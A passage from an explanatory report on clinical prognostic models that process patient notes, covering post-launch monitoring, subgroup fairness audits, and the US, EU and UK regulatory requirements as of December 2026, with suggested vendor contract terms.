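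Outcomes after launch are also harder to interpret, because a model that helps patients can look worse on calibration as well as on AUC. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of readmission for 100 patients, and follow-up calls prevent ten of the 30 expected readmissions. The observed rate is 20%, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital calls only patients with a predicted risk above 25% and recalibrates the model to predict 20% for these patients, they stop getting calls and their risk returns to 30%. The calls can also create a calibration gap between groups if they work better for patients who share a language with the nurse.

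Retraining a model on records made while clinicians were using it can teach the new version to count their responses to its warnings as deterioration. Developers trained CONCERN to predict events that included transfers to intensive care, and in the trial the risk of an unplanned transfer was 25% higher with the system. Some of those transfers were probably the timely response the system was meant to prompt. A new version trained on records from the same wards would count them as deterioration.

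One remedy is to withhold the score for a small, random share of patients or wards, so that the model doesn't influence their outcomes. This is easy to defend while the score's benefit is uncertain, but much harder once a trial has shown that it saves lives. The hospital could then alternate between two ways of responding to a flag, or check calibration only among patients just below the threshold for a flag, whose care the model barely affects.

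Each new version of the model needs its own test. When a vendor replaces the underlying language model, the hospital can run both versions on the same notes and count the patients in each group who gain or lose a flag. This takes days and requires no outcome data. If 2% of all patients lose their flag but 9% of those who need an interpreter do, the hospital keeps the old version running while someone reads those patients' notes.

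## What do regulators and health systems require before use?

Subgroup audits, silent trials and monitoring after launch are mostly voluntary. As of early December 2026, no general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a minimum sensitivity or calibration that a prognostic model must reach in each patient group. Existing statutes and regulations bind manufacturers, hospitals or both. Regulators issue guidance to explain how they interpret the law, but companies may comply in other ways. Checklists and accreditation advice are voluntary unless a hospital writes them into a contract.

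### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software that estimates a patient's risk. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information and support a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

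A model that processes only clinical notes meets the first condition, because text is neither an image nor a signal. The independent review condition is harder to meet. A fine-tuned model such as NYUTron returns only a number, which a clinician can't trace to particular findings in the note. A prompted model can write out reasons, but Ahsan and Wallace's experiment on race showed that these may not be the reasons behind its prediction. The Essen team's design at least gives the clinician extracted facts to check against the note.

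The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026. The revision deleted a statement in the 2022 version that software producing a risk score for a specific disease or condition was outside the exemption, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The agency also decided not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* reports that the FDA's examples of such software include a risk score. One example in the guidance, described by the National Law Review, estimates the longer-term risk of death and complications after a lung transplant.

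The change is less secure than an exemption. The FDA Law Blog points out that the FDA still considers software with a single output to fail one of the statutory conditions, and that it could withdraw its leniency. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*, the American Hospital Association asks the FDA to make the policy permanent.

The exemption may not help much with models that process notes. McDermott notes that, even in the risk-score example, software is not exempt if it uses inputs without established relevance to the recommendation. A model fine-tuned on whole notes uses whatever wording helps it predict the outcome, which might include "demanding" or a mention of a husband. Its developer would struggle to show that all of this wording has established medical relevance.

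Urgency also affects whether software qualifies for the exemption. The FDA removed most of the language that excluded software for time-critical decisions, but at least one such passage remains, according to the National Law Review. A readmission score that prompts a phone call within two days therefore fits the exemption more easily than an hourly deterioration alert.

### What the FDA recommends for AI devices

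If the software is a device that needs FDA review, the manufacturer generally has to show that it is safe and effective for its intended use, or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA's advice on how to do this for AI, issued in January 2025, is still a draft. In it, the agency recommends that manufacturers describe how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance both overall and for subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity. The draft sets no limit on the size of performance gaps between groups.

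The FDA had not finalized the draft by October 2026. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the second-tier list, to be completed if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it has moved to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Until the FDA finalizes the guidance, reporting subgroup results remains a draft recommendation, although reviewers can request them for a particular device.

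Regulation of generative AI, which writes text instead of returning only a score, is at an earlier stage. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy.

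The paper ranks risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives an example of the first scale: a risk score for a future cardiovascular event is less directive than an instruction to seek emergency care. To gain authorization, a manufacturer might first run the device on standard tests of knowledge, safety and generalizability, then confirm the results clinically, using methods that range from past patient records to a silent trial (which the FDA calls "shadow deployment") or a prospective study.

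The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorization in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. This is riskier for small patient groups, because monitoring can take years to reveal a problem in them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the agency has been reluctant to do this for other devices, although its guidance allows it, and that it is still seeking advice on sample sizes.

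Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper also leaves open which generative tools are devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, so formal rules could again take a long time.

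More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS's *GenAI* summarized them, and the advice conflicted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It warns that companies would design around sharp boundaries between categories. It also prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to a general judgment of "competency". The National Health Council, whose members include patient organizations, told the FDA in December 2025 that rules must prioritize consistent performance, and its principles for health AI include relevance across patient populations.

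The discussion paper probably covers a prompted model that writes its prediction and reasons, such as GPT-4o in the kidney-failure study. A fine-tuned model that returns only a probability fits the January 2025 draft better, so the draft is more relevant to most hospital-trained prognostic models.

### The civil-rights rule on decision support

A separate rule applies to hospitals rather than manufacturers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which includes most US hospitals. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a regulation that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024, section 92.210). The regulation covers AI as well as simpler tools (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination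 Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*).

The regulation places two continuing duties on hospitals (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability", and then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

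It is unclear how the first duty applies to free text. Clinical notes commonly open with the patient's age and sex, so a model that processes them receives both. Notes sometimes state race too, and Adam and colleagues showed that a model can often infer it when they don't. A developer might still argue that a model without a race field has no variable that measures race. A hospital can avoid this dispute by treating every model that uses notes as covered. The general ban on discriminating through such tools applies either way.

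The rule is in force, but enforcement is uncertain. Hospitals had to comply with the two duties by May 1, 2025. That year, the American College of Radiology wrote that changing priorities, a reorganization at HHS and the removal of online compliance resources had made the department's intentions unclear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 isn't among the parts listed in a Federal Register notice (2026), which confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

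HHS's Office for Civil Rights has given little public sign of using the rule. Its announcements on the HHS website from March to July 2026 have headlines about matters such as ransomware, web accessibility and conscience laws, and none mentions a decision support tool. This is weak evidence, since the office could be handling complaints without announcing them.

A second change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a final rule ending liability under its Title VI regulations for policies that have unequal effects but were not intended to discriminate. The rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

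Most of the problems in prognostic models are unintended, as was the cost algorithm's bias toward White patients. After the July change, a similar gap would no longer violate HHS's Title VI regulations by itself. Section 92.210 still requires reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination, but Section 1557 takes its grounds from Title VI and other civil-rights laws, so HHS may read "discrimination" more narrowly there as well. Unequal results could still have legal consequences, because the department says it will consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intent. A hospital that found and documented a large gap but did nothing about it would have a weak defense.

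### Are separate thresholds for each group legal?

Section 92.210 has no provision on thresholds, and using race in a tool isn't banned outright. But setting different thresholds by race has carried more legal risk in the United States since July 2026. Such thresholds can lead to different care for two patients with identical notes and the same predicted risk because their records list different races. In announcing the Title VI change, HHS criticized the old rules for encouraging "racial balancing" and said it would not press hospitals to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic.

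Recalibrating scores by race can select exactly the same patients as equalizing sensitivity across races, and it uses race in the same way. Recalibration is probably easier to defend because the hospital can show that it makes each patient's predicted risk more accurate, and a hospital can't make that argument for equalizing sensitivity. No clear rule guarantees that this defense would succeed. Calculating results by race for an audit is much safer than using race in the score because an audit doesn't change anyone's care.

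The safer correction addresses the cause of the gap. In the earlier example of long and short notes, sensitivity was 12 points lower in group B because more of its patients had short notes. If the hospital added laboratory results for every patient with a short note, regardless of race, sensitivity for short notes might rise from 50% to 65%. Overall sensitivity would then be 77% in group A and 71% in group B, which halves the gap.

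Even race-neutral corrections to a model need a medical reason. King & Spalding's *HHS Enforcement Restructuring Signals Compliance Risks* describes a letter in which the civil-rights office warned medical schools against using neutral proxies for race. The letter concerned admissions, but a hospital could face a similar objection if it chose a correction only because it tracked race. It would have a clinical explanation if it chose the correction because short notes lead to measurably worse predictions.

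### The transparency rule that is about to end

For almost two years, US hospitals could also get some fairness information through the certification program for electronic health record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended population, training data, known risks, validation and performance. Some concern fairness, such as how the developer tried to reduce bias. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

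The rule required disclosure, not good results. A vendor could comply while reporting a poor model.

ONC proposed to drop these requirements in December 2025, as part of a plan to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency said that the attributes, often called AI "model cards", had not demonstrated clinical utility and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC ultimately cut only 14 criteria. The final rule still dropped the model card requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives an estimated saving of $1.55 billion for the whole rule.

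ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was due for publication on October 28, 2026. It takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, except for some amendments that apply from January 1, 2027. The disclosure duty therefore ends within weeks.

Model cards gave the people who choose the software information that they otherwise have to negotiate for with each vendor, though ONC may be right that few doctors consult the cards while treating a patient.

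### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law and contains the most explicit duties on bias. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check before sale. Most software whose output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment meets these conditions under the EU's medical device rules. The EU's definition of a medical device explicitly includes prediction and prognosis, unlike the older British definition.

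Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system. Developers must check the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also suit the place of use, so notes from one Boston hospital would be a weak basis for a model sold in Spain. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include performance for specific groups where appropriate.

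European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity and health, which makes audits harder. The Act also lets developers process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data would not suffice and they apply strict safeguards. This exception allows an audit by ethnicity but does not generally permit using ethnicity to score patients.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 Act set their start date as August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. Meanwhile, the existing device rules still apply, and they require evidence of safety and performance for the intended patients.

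In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works under device regulations from 2002 that predate this kind of software. The regulations don't mention prognosis, but a prognostic model can still count as a device if it helps to diagnose, monitor or treat disease. Under non-binding principles that the MHRA published with the FDA and Canada's regulator in 2021, test data should represent the intended patients and include important subgroups. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. In October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

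The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use, extended its evidence framework for digital tools to AI in 2022. NICE expects companies to show how they have considered health inequalities and reduced bias. The framework is voluntary, but NHS buyers can use it to compare products.

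British equality law also limits the use of different thresholds by race. Under the Equality Act 2010, a hospital can justify treating people less favorably because of their age if it has a legitimate aim and acts proportionately. The Act provides no equivalent general defense for direct discrimination by race.

### Models that a hospital builds for itself

Many of the models studied for predicting outcomes from notes, including NYUTron, were developed by the institutions that test them. US rules fit such models poorly. Device law has no general exemption for software that a hospital writes, but FDA review centers on products that companies sell. The agency's regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice. That provision was written with individual clinicians in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that scores patients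 across a network of hospitals.

The transparency rule offers little help. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the source attributes as a requirement for developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified software. *ONC HTI-1*, a handbook for academic medical centers, argues that a hospital running its own model inside a certified record system is effectively the developer and must document the model. That broader reading will soon matter less because the requirement is ending.

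Section 92.210 applies to models that hospitals build themselves, because it depends on who uses a tool rather than who made it. These hospitals therefore have a legal duty to look for discrimination but may have no outside reviewer.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

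There is a reasonable case for a lighter process than full device review when a hospital trains a model and uses it on its own patients. The hospital has the notes, outcomes and clinicians needed to test the model, and a full review of each retrained version could make small improvements too expensive. But the same team often builds and judges the model, so the lighter process would need some independent check. It would also need a rule for sharing models, because the original hospital's testing would no longer justify lighter review if, for example, an academic center gave its model to a community hospital whose clinicians write different notes.

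EU medical device rules let a hospital make and use its own devices without the usual certification if it has a quality management system, documents the device, does not transfer it to another organization, and can explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

### What hospitals ask of vendors

As federal disclosure requirements shrink, procurement is becoming the main way for US hospitals to get results for patient subgroups. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on HHS RFI to Increase AI Adoption* (February 2026) warned that health care providers must assess the safety of certain tools themselves because the FDA does not review them, and that the administrative hurdles to adopting AI burden smaller hospitals most. It also reported that AI tools perform worse for groups such as children and older patients.

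Academic centers have started to standardize their questions. The handbook *ONC HTI-1* requires the 31 attributes on its intake checklist and reports that the federal rule led several large centers to adopt model cards. A hospital can still request the same information after the rule ends, but vendors will be free to refuse, so the hospital has the most influence before it signs a contract.

Accreditation bodies offer guidance rather than tests. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias assessment and staff training. A hospital following it would ask vendors how they tested for bias and whether the test patients resembled its own. In England, NHS organizations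 assess digital products against standard criteria in areas such as clinical safety, data protection and accessibility. A product can meet these criteria without anyone comparing its accuracy between patient groups.

A contract can secure what the guidance leaves open. Useful terms for a model that processes notes include:

- Subgroup results as fractions, with the number of patients who had the outcome, so that the hospital can see when a result is inconclusive.
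- Permission to run a silent trial before full payment, and access to every score with the text that produced it.
- Advance notice of any change to the model, including a change to an underlying language model from another company, and time to run both versions on the same notes.
- The right to share audit results with other hospitals, which can pool data on small groups.
- The right to stop using the model for a group, without penalty, if the audit shows a gap beyond an agreed limit.

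It also needs to be clear who is responsible for a tool after launch. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this doesn't always happen. She said hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

### Lighter rules or mandatory subgroup evidence?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that requirements should match the risk. A score that prompts an extra phone call can do less harm than one that guides end-of-life decisions, and a long review could deprive patients of a useful service. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that badly calibrated rules would discourage investment and delay access.

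Sample size strengthens this argument. In the earlier audit example, a group needed about 400 patients with the outcome to pass. At a readmission rate of 11%, a group that makes up 1% of discharges would need about 364,000 total discharges to reach that number. If regulators required every model to pass such a test for every group, only the largest companies could comply, and hospital-built models would largely disappear. Even a vendor that passed would have shown only that its model works on average across its customers, not that it works at a particular hospital.

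Supporters of mandatory evidence can point out that developers rarely test for fairness unless required to, and that outside researchers had to expose the bias in the cost algorithm. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association also wrote that existing device frameworks don't yet fully account for model bias and drift.

The sample-size argument also supports regulators requiring vendors to produce fairness evidence, because small hospitals can't produce it themselves. If a hospital has 5,000 discharges a year and a group makes up 3% of them, then at the same readmission rate it would see about 16 readmissions a year in that group and need 24 years to reach 400. A vendor with 100 such hospitals could reach 400 in about three months.

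A duty to report would avoid much of this conflict. Vendors would publish the number of patients, the result and its uncertainty interval for each group, and could report "inconclusive" where the numbers were too small. This is far less demanding than proving equal performance, and it fits the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's own request that evaluations identify where a system does and does not perform reliably. Regulators could reserve pass-or-fail limits for uses in which an error could lead clinicians to withhold care. Local audits would still be necessary, and someone would have to check that the vendor's outcome labels were sound.

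### Matching requirements to evidence

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support software | Binding law (2016), with nonbinding FDA guidance (January 2026) | A written purpose limited to health professionals, the facts behind each score, and published support for the relevance of each input |
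| FDA review of AI devices | Binding law, with draft advice on subgroups (January 2025) | Results for each subgroup with intervals, and a comparison of test patients with intended patients |
| FDA approach to generative AI | Discussion paper only (August 2026) | None required yet; a silent trial with results by group would be good preparation |
| Section 92.210 | Binding on hospitals; enforcement uncertain | An inventory of tools, a subgroup audit of each, and a dated record of the corrections made |
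| Title VI | Binding; HHS dropped liability for unintended effects in July 2026 | A documented clinical reason for any use of race in a score or threshold |
| ONC source attributes | Binding until the final rule takes effect around the end of 2026 | A completed model card, which hospitals can later require by contract |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding law; start date for devices August 2027 in the 2024 text, with a delay proposed | Records of data sources, representativeness, bias checks and corrections for the intended patients and place of use |
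| MHRA principles and NICE framework | Guidance (2021 and 2022) | Tests on representative UK patients, including important subgroups, and an account of steps against bias |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary (September 2025) | A named owner, a local bias assessment, a monitoring plan and staff training |
| Vendor contract | Voluntary until both sides sign | Subgroup fractions, a silent trial on local notes, and tests of each new version |
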